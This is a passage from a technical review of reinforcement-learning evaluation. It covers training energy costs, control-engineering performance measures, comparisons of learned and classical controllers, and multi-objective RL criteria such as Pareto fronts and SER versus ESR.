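| A2C | 14.16 kWh | 970 s | 0.038 | 1 |
| QR-DQN | 15.89 kWh | 777 s | 0.019 | 0 |
| RecurrentPPO | 23.25 kWh | 1,586 s | 0.021 | 1 |

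The abstract reports that ARS used up to 24% less energy than DQN, but the table shows that it used 24% of DQN's energy, or 76% less. The table's figure fits the ratios of performance to energy much better. ARS achieved 2.7 times as much performance per kWh as DQN and 4.3 times as much as QR-DQN. A 24% reduction in energy at equal performance would have made ARS only 1.3 times as efficient as DQN. Since ARS used about a quarter of DQN's energy but was only 2.7 times as efficient, its normalised score must have been roughly two thirds of DQN's. The abstract contains the same error for carbon. QR-DQN emitted 68% as much as RecurrentPPO, which is 32% less, not 68% less.

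The energy figures are doubtful. For RecurrentPPO to use 23.25 kWh in 1,586 seconds, the computer would have had to draw about 53 kW, and a workstation with one graphics processor draws less than 1 kW. DQN used 5.19 kWh in 702 seconds on Beam Rider but 29.56 kWh in 649 seconds on Breakout, so the ratios are uncertain too. The safer conclusion is that ARS needed the fewest resources, because it used the least energy in all ten games and trained fastest in nine. Judged by time alone, though, it saved about 45% compared with DQN, not 76%. The costs at the national electricity price are ten times too high, since 2.83 kWh at 14 cents per kWh is 40 cents, not $3.96.

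Carbon emissions also depend on location. The carbon figures imply a grid that emits about 0.73 kg per kWh, so the 2.83 kWh for ARS produced 2.1 kg. On the average European grid, DQN's 11.60 kWh would have produced 2.0 kg, slightly less than the ARS figure even though DQN used four times as much electricity.

One million steps is very little training for Atari, where researchers commonly train for 200 million frames. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, all seven algorithms finished with average scores between −20.66 and −20.99. The best average in Breakout was 1.85 points. In Video Pinball, ARS scored 0 and TRPO scored almost 19,000. The algorithms used plain fully connected networks, which are poorly suited to screen images. Gardner and colleagues trained each algorithm from a single random seed.

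When no algorithm has learned a game, dividing the score by energy mostly favors algorithms that use little energy. A policy that pressed buttons at random would need no training energy, so it would beat all seven algorithms on this measure wherever its score was above zero. ARS did learn something useful in some games. In Centipede, it scored 4,180 for 2.66 kWh, while DQN scored 2,459 for 9.03 kWh. But PPO scored 6,419 for 9.08 kWh, so ARS's lower energy use doesn't help someone who needs a score of 6,000.

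The study therefore measures the energy used over a million steps, not the energy needed to learn to play. To measure learning, researchers would choose a target return, record the energy each algorithm used to reach it, and count the runs that never reached it.

### Where the training energy goes

In reinforcement learning, the computer has to produce the training data as well as learn from it. Yang, Wan and Sun (2025), in *Energy Consumption Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided training into stages and measured the graphics processor's power use during each one. They trained PPO, SAC and DQN on simple tasks such as cart-pole and on HalfCheetah. More than 60% of the energy went to choosing actions, running the simulator, and storing and loading data, rather than to updating the networks.

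The graphics processor uses most of this energy while it waits for the simulator, which runs on the main processor. While PPO collects a batch of experience, the graphics processor's power falls to around 30 W, close to its idle level of 26 W, but collection takes so long that the energy adds up. DQN updates its network every five steps, which keeps the graphics processor in a high-power state even when it is not computing.

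Yang and colleagues did not measure the main processor, which runs the simulator, so data collection's true share may be higher than 60%. But they count loading data for a network update as part of the interaction, which raises the share for SAC and DQN. The networks were also small. Making a small network twelve times larger raised energy use by only 5%, but tripling the size of a larger one raised it by 30%, so updates probably take a larger share of the energy in bigger projects.

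Algorithms that take longer to train can have abilities that faster ones lack. Dizon-Paradis, Wormald and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Usage Evaluation of Discrete Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, recorded the training time and memory use, but not the energy use, of 16 algorithms on 468 variants of 23 small tasks. They estimated that training on all the variants with a single machine would take 27 days for DQN and 279 days for Boot DQN, which trains 20 networks together to encourage exploration. DQN had the better average score in most categories, but in tasks that require exploration, Boot DQN scored 33 out of 100 and no other algorithm scored more than 6.

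The time measured for an algorithm can also depend partly on its code. Dizon-Paradis and colleagues ran DQN from two different libraries. On the basic tasks, one version took 12 minutes on average and scored 51, while the other took 90 minutes and scored 77. Each result comes from one random seed.

### Fewer interactions or fewer hours?

An algorithm is sample-efficient if it reaches a given return after few interactions with the environment, which is what most learning curves measure. Ranking algorithms by elapsed (wall-clock) time can give the opposite order, as the gap in training time between SAC and PPO in Tomilin and colleagues' experiments already suggested.

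*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 Control Suite tasks with six seeds each, plotting the same training runs against both interactions and time. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer interactions than PPO, but PPO often reached a good policy in less time because it collected experience from 2,048 simulated copies of the task at once on a graphics processor. On finger-spin, in which a robot finger spins an object, PPO clearly needed more interactions but clearly took less time.

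SAC and TD-MPC2 ran in their usual setup, with one copy of the task each, so the comparison reflects how people commonly use the three algorithms but does not establish that PPO learns faster on equal terms. Other researchers have begun to run SAC with many parallel copies, which could narrow the gap. In their plots against time, Hamed and colleagues highlight the best of the six runs and calculate the times from an average time per step. The other five curves also show what a single training run might produce.

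Which measure to use depends on where the experience comes from. At 50 actions per second, a million interactions take a single real robot 5.6 hours, and 40 million take more than nine days, during which its parts wear out. Sample efficiency therefore matters most when training on a real robot. A fast simulator can run the same 40 million steps quickly, and an engineer who trains a policy there several times a day cares about how many hours each run takes.

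Hamed and colleagues did not measure energy, and a shorter run does not always use less of it. If PPO finishes in a third of the time, it saves energy only if the computer draws less than three times as much power as it does during the longer run.

Hamed and colleagues also tested whether PPO is popular for robots because it works better with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training, such as masses, friction and motor strength, so that the policy can handle a real machine that differs from the simulation. They trained each algorithm without randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges, then tested the policies under changed physics without further training. Randomisation often helped all three algorithms and favoured none consistently. Wider ranges were not always better, and on finger-spin the narrowest range worked well even under physics outside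 it. They tested only each algorithm's best policy among the training seeds, so these results do not show how often an ordinary run would transfer as well.

### When does running cost more than training?

Training energy is a one-off cost, and running energy accumulates for as long as the policy is in use. The number of actions at which the two are equal is

$$N = \frac{E_{\text{train}}}{E_{\text{action}}}$$

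The 3 kWh training run from the carbon example used 10.8 million joules. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) reports the energy per action of small networks that control a brain implant. One network used 4.61 millijoules per action on a Jetson, an embedded computer with a graphics processor. Another used 0.164 millijoules on a neuromorphic chip, which computes with brief electrical spikes and is almost idle between them.

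| Device | Actions until running matches training | Time at 50 actions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson | 2.3 billion | 1.5 years |
| Neuromorphic chip | 66 billion | 42 years |

These times are too long for a Jetson that runs only the policy, because the computer also draws power between actions. The measured 4.61 millijoules, used 50 times a second, average only 0.23 W. If the whole computer stays on and draws 7.5 W, it uses 3 kWh in 400 hours, or 17 days. Lowering the processor's clock speed reduces its power but lengthens each inference, which can cancel the saving and delay the action. *ActTune* (2026), a method for robots that run large models, therefore aims to reduce the energy per successful task, which includes the energy spent on failed attempts.

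Estimates of training energy are usually too low as well. An engineer who tries 20 settings with ten seeds each runs the training 200 times and uses 600 kWh, not counting the energy used to generate any data recorded from another controller. At 7.5 W, one robot would take nine years to use that much energy, while a thousand robots would take 80 hours.

Self-driving cars are the extreme case. *Data Centers on Wheels* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2023) modelled emissions from the on-board computers of a global fleet. According to the US National Science Foundation's summary, the 840 W computers in a billion cars, each driven for an hour a day, would emit about as much as all the world's data centres did at the time. These computers would use 840 GWh a day, so even a training programme that used 1 GWh would match less than two minutes of the fleet's average consumption.

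## What do control engineers measure that return leaves out?

A policy can compute its actions in time, use little electricity and still control its machine badly. Control engineers measured the quality of control long before reinforcement learning existed. Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, sorts the usual measures into three groups: how closely the system follows its target, how hard the controller drives the actuators, and how far the real system can differ from the model before control fails.

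### One step response

The standard test is a step, in which the target suddenly changes and engineers record how the system moves to the new value. Suppose an operator asks a robot to turn a joint from 0° to 10°, and the joint passes through these angles:

| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0° | 6° | 12° | 9° | 10.4° | 10° | 10° |

- Rise time is how long the joint takes to first reach the target. With straight lines between the readings, that is 1.7 s. Some engineers count only the time from 10% to 90% of the step, which gives 1.3 s.
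- Overshoot is how far the joint goes past the target, here 2° or 20% of the step.
- Settling time is how long the joint takes to enter a narrow band around its final value and stay there. It is 4.5 s for a band of ±2% and 3.4 s for ±5%.
- Steady-state error is the gap that remains at the end, which is zero here.

Two integrals summarise the tracking error $e(t)$ over the whole test:

$$\text{ISE} = \int_0^T e(t)^2\,dt \qquad \text{ITAE} = \int_0^T t\,|e(t)|\,dt$$

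The integral of squared error (ISE) mostly reflects large errors, while the integral of time-weighted absolute error (ITAE) gives more weight to errors that persist. Summing over readings taken once a second gives an ISE of 121.2 and an ITAE of 12.6. The wobble from 2 s onwards makes up 4% of the ISE and 68% of the ITAE.

If the reward at each reading is minus the squared error, this response has a return of −121.2. A joint that passes through 5.5°, 9° and 9.7° and then stops at 10° never overshoots, but its return is slightly lower, at −121.3.

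Controllers with the same integral squared error (ISE) can overshoot by very different amounts. *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) compared learned and classical controllers on four tasks, including a simulated chemical reactor. On the reactor, DDPG and TD-MPC2 both had an ISE of 1.20, but DDPG did not overshoot, while TD-MPC2 overshot by 34.5%.

### Effort, smoothness and limits

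The second group of measures concerns the command $u(t)$ that the controller sends. Control effort is the integral of its size, and the usual measure of smoothness is the integral of its rate of change, where lower is smoother:

$$\text{IACE} = \int_0^T |u(t)|\,dt \qquad \text{IACER} = \int_0^T \left|\frac{du}{dt}\right| dt$$

Engineers also record the largest command, because every actuator saturates. A rudder, for example, can turn only so far and so fast, and it cannot follow commands beyond those limits.

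Return can miss rapid switching in the control signal. Suppose a policy holds a 1 kg load in place on a frictionless rail by pushing it left and right with 5 N, switching direction every 20 ms. The load moves back and forth by only half a millimetre. If the reward at each step is 1 minus the distance from the target in metres, the return over 1,000 steps is more than 999.7, compared with 1,000 for leaving the load at rest on the target. The two returns are almost the same, even though the first policy makes the motor reverse 50 times a second.

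Return can also favour a policy that breaks a limit. Suppose a safety limit lies 2 cm beyond the target, and a fast policy overshoots the target by up to 3 cm for ten steps. It loses at most 0.3 points for the overshoot. A cautious policy that never overshoots but spends 20 extra steps about 10 cm away loses 2 points, so it ranks lower. Engineers therefore count violations and record how long each one lasts and how far it goes past the limit.

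Policies with nearly equal returns can differ widely in how smoothly they act. In *DAMPER*, Ko, Goo and Hong (2026) trained TD3 and six variants designed for smoother actions on a pendulum task. The seven average returns were between −153 and −159, a negligible difference given a spread of about 80 between seeds, but a score for how much the actions oscillate ranged from 0.41 to 3.29.

Smoother control often lowers return on harder tasks. On Hopper, Ko and colleagues' method cut the oscillation score of TD3 from 3.06 to 0.24, but return fell from 3604 to 3078. Smoothness alone is no better a guide than return, since one version of the method had the lowest oscillation score of all on Hopper, 0.05, but a return of only 317.

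The shaking comes partly from how these algorithms learn. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) traces it to the learned value function. Training adjusts the policy's actions in the direction that increases their estimated value, and if that direction differs sharply between neighbouring states, the actions do too. On a real machine, the shaking wastes energy, speeds up wear and causes vibration fatigue.

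The simplest ways to smooth a policy's actions have drawbacks. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), filtering the actions makes a robot respond less well to pushes, while adding a reward penalty for rapid action changes requires manual tuning. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that copy recorded movements, the policy trained without smoothness penalties copied more movements successfully, but its commands contained more high-frequency energy on 4,309 of 4,319 recordings.

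On heavy machines, the risk of mechanical damage can determine how the controller is designed. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) trained a speed controller for a 23-tonne loader. Abrupt commands can damage the loader's transmission, so they gave the policy the size of its last change in command as an input, to help it act smoothly. On the real loader, the policy followed speed commands accurately and its engine commands were smooth. Because a learned policy comes with no safety guarantee, they also added a filter that predicts the loader's path and corrects commands that would break a limit.

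### Disturbances and inaccurate models

To test disturbance rejection, engineers push the system away from its target and time its recovery. In Agyei and colleagues' reactor, TD3 brought the output back to within 2% of the target in about 3.5 s, while the classical controller took 6 s.

Two margins describe how much model error a controller can tolerate. The gain margin is the factor by which every command can grow before the system becomes unstable. A common minimum is a factor of two, usually given as about 6 dB (20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor). The delay margin is the longest extra delay the system can tolerate, and slow inference uses up some of it. Sarhadi suggests a delay margin of about 10% of the rise time. For linear systems, engineers can calculate both margins from the equations. With a neural network, they can instead increase the gain or delay in a simulator until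 control fails.

A policy can do well on the model it trained on and fail on a slightly different one. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, trained a PPO policy to fly a simulated quadrotor with idealised motors along curved paths, then tested it with motors that respond gradually and saturate. Its average reward was 2.9 out of a possible 15, and its typical position error was 0.86 m. A policy trained with the realistic motors scored 13.1, with an error of 0.16 m. A classical controller tuned on the idealised motors still scored 12.7 on the realistic ones.

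The learned controller lost less reward under other changes. When the quadrotor's mass, inertia and thrust varied within a 20% range in both training and testing, PPO's reward fell from 14.2 to 13.6, while the classical controller's fell from 13.4 to 12.2. Robustness results therefore have to name the change tested, such as slower motors or a heavier load.

### Four learned controllers and a classical one

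Agyei and colleagues applied nearly all of these measures to DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2. An earlier version of their work, the July 2025 preprint *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, has the same authors, algorithms and tasks, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

The classical baseline was linear-quadratic-integral control (LQI). It multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, $u = -Kx$, where $x$ also includes the tracking error added up over time. The matrix minimises

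$$J = \int \left(x^\top Q x + u^\top R u\right) dt$$

for a linear model of the plant, where $Q$ sets the price of errors and $R$ the price of effort. The learned controllers trained on the negative of the same cost, so all five pursued the same objective.

The first three tasks in the table are simulated. In the second, the controller pushes one of two masses joined by a spring, and in the third, it steers an underwater vehicle. The fourth task is controlling the altitude of a real 27 g quadrotor. Lower values are better throughout the table, and the ranges cover the four learned controllers.

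| Task | Settling time, LQI | Settling time, learned | ISE, LQI | ISE, learned | IACER, LQI | IACER, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 7.7 s | 3.3–8.1 s | 2.0 | 1.0–1.2 | 1.7 | 1.4–3.5 |
| Two masses | 5.7 s | 7.7–10.7 s | 6.0 | 7.1–8.6 | 45.9 | 10.9–22.4 |
| Underwater vehicle | 6.6 s | 2.8–4.5 s | 15.2 | 1.7–7.4 | 10.0 | 11.1–65.5 |
| Real quadrotor | 3.6 s | 3.0–4.3 s | 1.6 | 1.8–2.3 | 18.0 | 4.0–8.0 |

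LQI tracked the target more accurately on two tasks, where it was also rougher, and less accurately on the other two. Agyei and colleagues praise the smoothness of LQI's commands on the two-mass task, but its IACER there is the highest of the five.

The stability margins differ even more. On the two masses, LQI's gain margin was 21 dB, so its commands could grow about elevenfold before the system became unstable. The learned controllers had gain margins of 1.4 to 2.9 dB, or a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. A motor 40% stronger than the model assumed could make any of them unstable. However, they tolerated delays of 0.25 to 0.52 s, compared with 0.17 s for LQI.

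The result most favourable to learning came from a harder test on the underwater vehicle. Agyei and colleagues limited the rudder's angle and speed, and added a disturbance, sensor noise and an unmodelled lag in the dynamics. LQI oscillated without bound, while all four learned controllers stayed stable without having trained for these conditions. However, they controlled the vehicle poorly, with overshoots of 20% to 58% and settling times of 18 to 25 s.

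Two choices in the study affect the comparison. The main tables show the best of five training runs for each learned algorithm. On the underwater vehicle, TD3's best run settled in 2.8 s and overshot by 8.6%, while its five runs averaged 3.5 s and 11.1%. LQI used the same weights on every task and was not tuned for any of them. Agyei and colleagues chose this to avoid favouring classical control, but an engineer would normally tune the controller for each machine.

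### What a well-tuned baseline changes

LQI failed the hard test because of windup. LQI adds up the tracking error over time, and when the rudder reaches its limit, the error persists and the sum keeps growing. By the time the vehicle reaches its target heading, the sum is so large that the rudder keeps pushing the vehicle past it. Engineers have long prevented this with anti-windup, a small addition that corrects the controller while the actuator is at its limit, but Agyei and colleagues' LQI did not have it.

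Sarhadi had run nearly the same test in 2025, on a linear model of the same vehicle. One of his controllers was a PD controller, which computes its command from the current error and its rate of change. It also became unstable. Adding a single anti-windup gain fixed it:

| Controller | Overshoot | Settling time | IACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| PD with one anti-windup gain | 1.0% | 2.8 s | 96,100 |
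| Model predictive control with the rudder's limits | 3.1% | 3.8 s | 102 |
| DDPG | 9.0% | 5.6 s | 34,700 |

The improved PD controller settled in half the time DDPG took. Its commands were extremely rough because it reacted strongly to sensor noise, though Sarhadi notes that filtering could reduce the roughness. DDPG took days to tune, whereas the PD controller has three parameters. The hard test therefore shows that learned controllers can handle saturation without special design, but it doesn't show that classical controllers are unable to handle it.

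Kunapuli and colleagues found the same problem in earlier quadrotor studies, where learned controllers often had unfair advantages over classical ones. Researchers had optimised the learned policy for the task's reward but tuned the classical gains by hand, often for hovering rather than following a path. Some classical controllers also lacked information about where the path would go next. Removing each of these differences improved the classical controller.

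When the policy and the classical controller were treated equally, their average rewards were close, at 14.2 and 13.4 for a plain quadrotor and 13.6 and 13.8 for one with an arm. The policy recovered faster from a bad start but kept a small permanent error, while the classical controller recovered more slowly but its error shrank to zero. Averaging over the episode combines recovery speed and remaining error, so a longer test favours the classical controller.

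The task determines which behaviour matters. When the quadrotor with an arm had 1.5 s to catch each ball, the policy caught all of them and the classical controller caught 49%. With 2 s, the policy caught 99% and the classical controller 97%. All these results are from simulation.

A strong baseline can also have an unfair advantage. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) simulates an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. It reports a typical error of 0.142 m for PPO and 0.146 m for a classical method that uses the simulator's exact equations. No one has exact equations for a real vehicle, so the classical method's result is an upper limit on its real-world performance.

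Evidence from real machines is scarcer. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) compares a policy with a fusion device's existing PID controller, which is a PD controller that also uses the accumulated error. In seven experiments, PID held the plasma in position for 100 ms, then the policy took over for 100 ms. The average error was usually 1 to 5 mm for both, and the policy used a lower voltage every time. The policy's control worsened when the plasma current began to fall, because the plant no longer matched the model.

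Learned and classical control can also be combined. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DDPG alone swung a simulated industrial plant's controls between extremes and never reached a stable state, while a hybrid of PID and a learned policy came close to the best possible reward.

### Scaling servers and other resources

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on the role of the baseline. It introduces RLScale-Bench, a benchmark in which the controller decides how many copies of a web service to run as traffic changes. Unlike in steering a vehicle, the action is a whole number of copies, a decision is due only every 15 s, and there is no momentum to cause overshoot or motor to wear out. The results are therefore weak evidence about physical machines.

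The baseline is a one-line rule that aims to keep the processors 70% busy:

$$\text{copies needed} = \left\lceil \text{current copies} \times \frac{\text{processor use in \%}}{70} \right\rceil$$

Four copies at 90% give 5.14, which rounds up to six. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with six algorithms on six traffic patterns, with five seeds each. They report that the rule had the lowest cost on every pattern. That leaves out DDPG, which was cheaper still because it always ran a single copy and broke the service limits constantly. On bursty traffic, the results were:

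| Controller | Cost | Limit violations |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | $0.0025 | 30.0 |
| PPO | $0.0031 | 13.7 |
| SAC | $0.0037 | 8.1 |
| DDPG | $0.0011 | 125.0 |

PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule at 24% higher cost. When traffic suddenly spiked, the rule had 15.0 violations and the learned controllers had at least 18.9, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the best algorithms also beat the rule on violations in that case. SAC had 1.9 violations on randomly drifting traffic, compared with 10.8 for the rule. The absolute counts are hard to interpret because some exceed 900 in a test with 240 decisions.

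Zhang and colleagues tested the rule only at a 70% target, a common production setting, though they call the rule calibrated. By their model of processor use, a target of around 57% would make the rule cost about as much as PPO and leave more spare capacity for bursts. Without that test, we can't tell how much of PPO's advantage comes from learning and how much from running more copies. The learned controllers also had disadvantages. They trained for only 50,000 steps, and SAC, TD3 and DDPG had to convert a continuous output into one of five choices.

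*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to learning. It simulates a dam, an elevator, a small power grid, a robot that picks up objects, currency trading and a town's water network. Standard algorithms beat simple rules on every task except trading. There, neither PPO nor DQN consistently beat buying and holding, though the daily results of both varied less. On the power grid, PPO earned more on average than the rules but with a large variance.

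Most of the baseline rules would be easy to improve on. They include choosing actions at random, always releasing the maximum amount of water, and never using the grid's battery. For deciding which object the robot should pick up next, the only baseline is random choice. The water network has a more realistic baseline, a set of default rules that switch the pumps according to the tank level. DQN kept the town better supplied than those rules did, and its results varied little between episodes.

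## How does multi-objective reinforcement learning handle several goals?

Agyei and colleagues trained their controllers on a single cost that added tracking error to control effort, and separated the two only when they evaluated the results. Multi-objective reinforcement learning also keeps the goals separate during training. The environment returns one reward for each goal at every step, so each policy has several returns, and someone has to decide how to compare policies.

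### Rewards and values as vectors

Researchers describe an ordinary control task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a discount factor and a reward function. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the multi-objective version by changing only the reward function, which now returns a vector with one number for each of $d$ objectives:

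$$\mathbf{R}: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d, \qquad d \ge 2$$

The value of a policy is then a vector too:

$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\, \mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\, \mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\right]$$

Suppose a wheeled robot receives one reward equal to the metres it travels and another equal to minus the joules it uses. If it moves 0.1 m and uses 2 J in one step, the reward is (0.1, −2). After 1,000 such steps, its undiscounted return is (100, −2000).

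One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The robot's policy at (100, −2000) dominates the one at (90, −2000), which covers less distance for the same energy. Neither it nor the policy at (120, −3000) dominates the other, because the latter goes further but uses more energy. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front.

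Choosing among the policies on the front requires a utility function $u$, which turns the vector into one number based on a user's preferences. Researchers usually assume that $u$ is monotonically increasing, so a gain on one objective with no loss on the others always raises utility.

### A policy that no weighted sum selects

Linear scalarisation, the weighted sum, is the simplest utility function and the most common. Some policies on the Pareto front can never win under it. Imagine a household robot that scores up to 10 points a day for cleaning the kitchen and up to 10 for cleaning the bathroom. It has three possible policies:

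- clean only the kitchen, for (10, 0)
- clean only the bathroom, for (0, 10)
- clean both rooms roughly, for (4, 4)

The three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and, for rough cleaning, (4, 4) on the kitchen and bathroom. None dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front. With weight $w$ on the kitchen and $1-w$ on the bathroom, their weighted scores are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. At least one of the first two is always 5 or more, so rough cleaning never has the highest score. If it scored (6, 6), it would win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

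A user who hates having a filthy room might judge the robot by its worse room instead:

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \min(v_1, v_2)$$

The three policies now score 0, 0 and 4, so rough cleaning is the best choice. Training a policy for every possible weight would never produce it.

Hayes and colleagues found a similar result with a simulated dam. The policy decides how much water to release, and it must avoid flooding upstream while meeting demand downstream. These objectives conflict because there is too little inflow to meet demand fully. They used evolution strategies to train one policy for each of 30 randomly chosen weights. Most of the 30 policies ended up near the same point, with −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for demand. A multi-objective version of the same method spread its policies much more evenly along the front, and needed one training run instead of 30. However, both methods used the same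 settings, and the single-objective one might have done better with different ones.

### Does the average come before or after the utility?

Suppose the robot tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to clean only the kitchen or only the bathroom. Its average return is (5, 5). Whether this is better than a steady (4, 4) depends on whether we average the returns before or after applying the utility function.

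One option is to average first. Researchers call this criterion scalarised expected returns (SER):

$$u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{G}\right]\right)$$

The other is to apply the utility function to the return vector $\mathbf{G}$ of each episode and then average, which they call expected scalarised returns (ESR):

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\mathbf{G}\right)\right]$$

For the owner who judges the robot by its worse room, the results are:

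| | Coin flip | Steady (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the expected vector (SER) | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of each episode (ESR) | 0 | 4 |

The first criterion favours the coin flip, even though one of the rooms is filthy every day. It evaluates the average day, which nobody in the house experiences. The second criterion therefore suits someone who is affected by each episode separately. The first suits a user who deals only with totals over many episodes, such as a company that pays one electricity bill for thousands of runs.

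Hayes and colleagues use a commuter to show when the average outcome matters and when each individual outcome does. If the employer is flexible, early days can make up for late ones, so the average journey time matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. Individual outcomes also matter for patients, because they usually go through a treatment once.

With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference. At equal weights the coin flip scores 5 on every day and 5 on average.

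The coin flip also shows a problem with the Pareto front, which is meant to list the sensible options. The flip's expected vector of (5, 5) dominates (4, 4), so if the robot may act at random, the front leaves out rough cleaning, the policy that suits this owner best. Röpke (2026) makes the same point in the doctoral thesis *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, using two medical treatments that trade effectiveness against comfort. One has the better averages but is always either ineffective or very uncomfortable, while the other is moderately good at both.

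Röpke solves this by comparing the whole distributions of returns. For every pair of thresholds, he takes the probability that both returns are at or below them. One policy can dominate another only if its probability is never higher than the other's. At (4, 4), the probability is 1 for steady cleaning and 0 for the coin flip, so steady cleaning cannot dominate. At (10, 0), it is 0 for steady cleaning and one half for the coin flip, so the coin flip cannot dominate either. Both policies therefore stay on the list.

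The resulting set contains the whole Pareto front and can be larger, leaving more policies to store and choose from. Röpke proves that it includes the best policy for every user in a certain class, who values an improvement on one objective less when the other is already good. The cleaning robot's owner is not in that class, because a clean kitchen is worth nothing to her until the bathroom improves. Neither is the patient in Röpke's example, whose utility is effectiveness multiplied by comfort. The method keeps the best policy in both examples, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

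### Utility at several timescales

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) point out a third possibility in *It's a matter of timescale*, which is to apply the utility function at every step. Suppose the robot cleans the kitchen in the morning for (10, 0) and the bathroom in the afternoon for (0, 10). The day's total is (10, 10), which has a utility of 10, but the morning and afternoon each have a utility of 0 when judged separately. Step-by-step utility makes sense for harm that happens at once, such as a collision, where one hard impact is much worse than many light ones.

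Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can involve all three timescales. Their example schedule assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task, reduced by the worker's skill, plus some noise. The limits are about 25 units a day and 400 a month. The most skilled worker receives 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, which is within the daily limit but adds up to 525 over 30 days, exceeding the monthly limit.

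They trained a separate algorithm for each criterion, with three seeds. When they applied utility to each day, the workers stayed on the tasks that matched their skills. When they applied it to each month, the policy rotated the workers and kept all three near 400. When they applied it to the long-run average, the policy protected the two more skilled workers and mostly gave the most toxic task to the least skilled one. A fourth algorithm, which multiplied all three utilities together, did this more strongly.

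These differences come at least partly from the algorithms. The monthly utility adds up a score for each worker, which is about 1 far below the limit, 0.5 at the limit and almost 0 far above it. Three workers at the limit of 400 therefore score 1.5. Giving the least skilled worker the most toxic task every day keeps the other two below 250 and scores more than 1.9, so the rotating policy is not the best one even by the criterion it was trained on. The choice of utility function also matters, because adding up the workers' scores makes it worthwhile to sacrifice one of them. An employer who finds that unacceptable needs a utility that depends on the worst-off worker.

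### Choosing what to learn

Hayes and colleagues recommend starting from the user rather than from the algorithm. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect everything already known about the user's utility function.
2. Decide whether the policy may act at random.
3. Work out from this which policy or set of policies to learn.
4. Choose an algorithm that learns it.
5. If the result is a set, give the user a way to choose from it.

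The third step has a fairly precise answer when the user cares about expected values:

| Utility function | Preferences known before training | Preferences unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | one ordinary policy | the best ordinary policy for every possible weight |
| Any increasing function, random choice allowed | a random mixture of ordinary policies | the same set as for weighted sums, which users can mix |
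| Any increasing function, no random choice | one policy with memory | the Pareto front of policies with memory |

For the household robot, the set for weighted sums contains only (10, 0) and (0, 10). Choosing between them by coin toss gives (5, 5) on average, so a user who accepts randomness and cares only about averages needs no other policies. But randomness is unacceptable in many applications. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a dam policy that performs well on average but has some chance of draining the reservoir onto the town below.

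A policy can use memory instead of randomness to balance several goals. In one of Röpke's examples, a delivery robot earns (3, 0) for collecting a package and (0, 3) for delivering one, and both actions lead back to the same state. A policy without memory or randomness must always choose the same action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always collecting gives a discounted return of (30, 0). A policy that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, which gives about (15.8, 14.2).

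### One policy for known preferences

If the utility function is a known weighted sum, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward. Other utility functions are harder to handle because most algorithms split a return into the reward so far and the value of what comes next, and utility doesn't split that way. Suppose utility is the smaller of the two returns, and the household robot has already earned (10, 0) in the kitchen and can add either (0, 10) or (4, 4). On their own, these options have utilities of 0 and 4, so (4, 4) looks better. Added to what the robot has already earned, they give totals of (10, 10) and (14, 4), with utilities of 10 and 4, so (0, 10) is the better choice.

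Expected utility policy gradient (EUPG) handles this by learning from whole episodes. It optimises the expected utility of each episode, as follows:

1. The policy plays an episode. At each step it receives the state and the reward vector collected so far.
2. For every step, the algorithm adds the rewards from before and after that step and applies the utility function to the total.
3. It adjusts the network to make actions more likely when they led to high utility, and then repeats the process with the new policy.

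For the utility of the expected vector, Mertens and colleagues use a version of PPO that applies the utility function to a vector predicted by the value network.

The expected vector brings a further difficulty when the environment is random, because the best action in one state can depend on what the policy does in another, even if the two never occur in the same episode. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start each morning upstairs or downstairs, and all three cleaning policies are available from both places. The best plan by the expected vector is to clean only the kitchen when starting on one floor and only the bathroom when starting on the other, which gives (5, 5). An algorithm that picks the best action in each state separately will choose (4, 4) in both, because a score of 4 is better than a score of 0.

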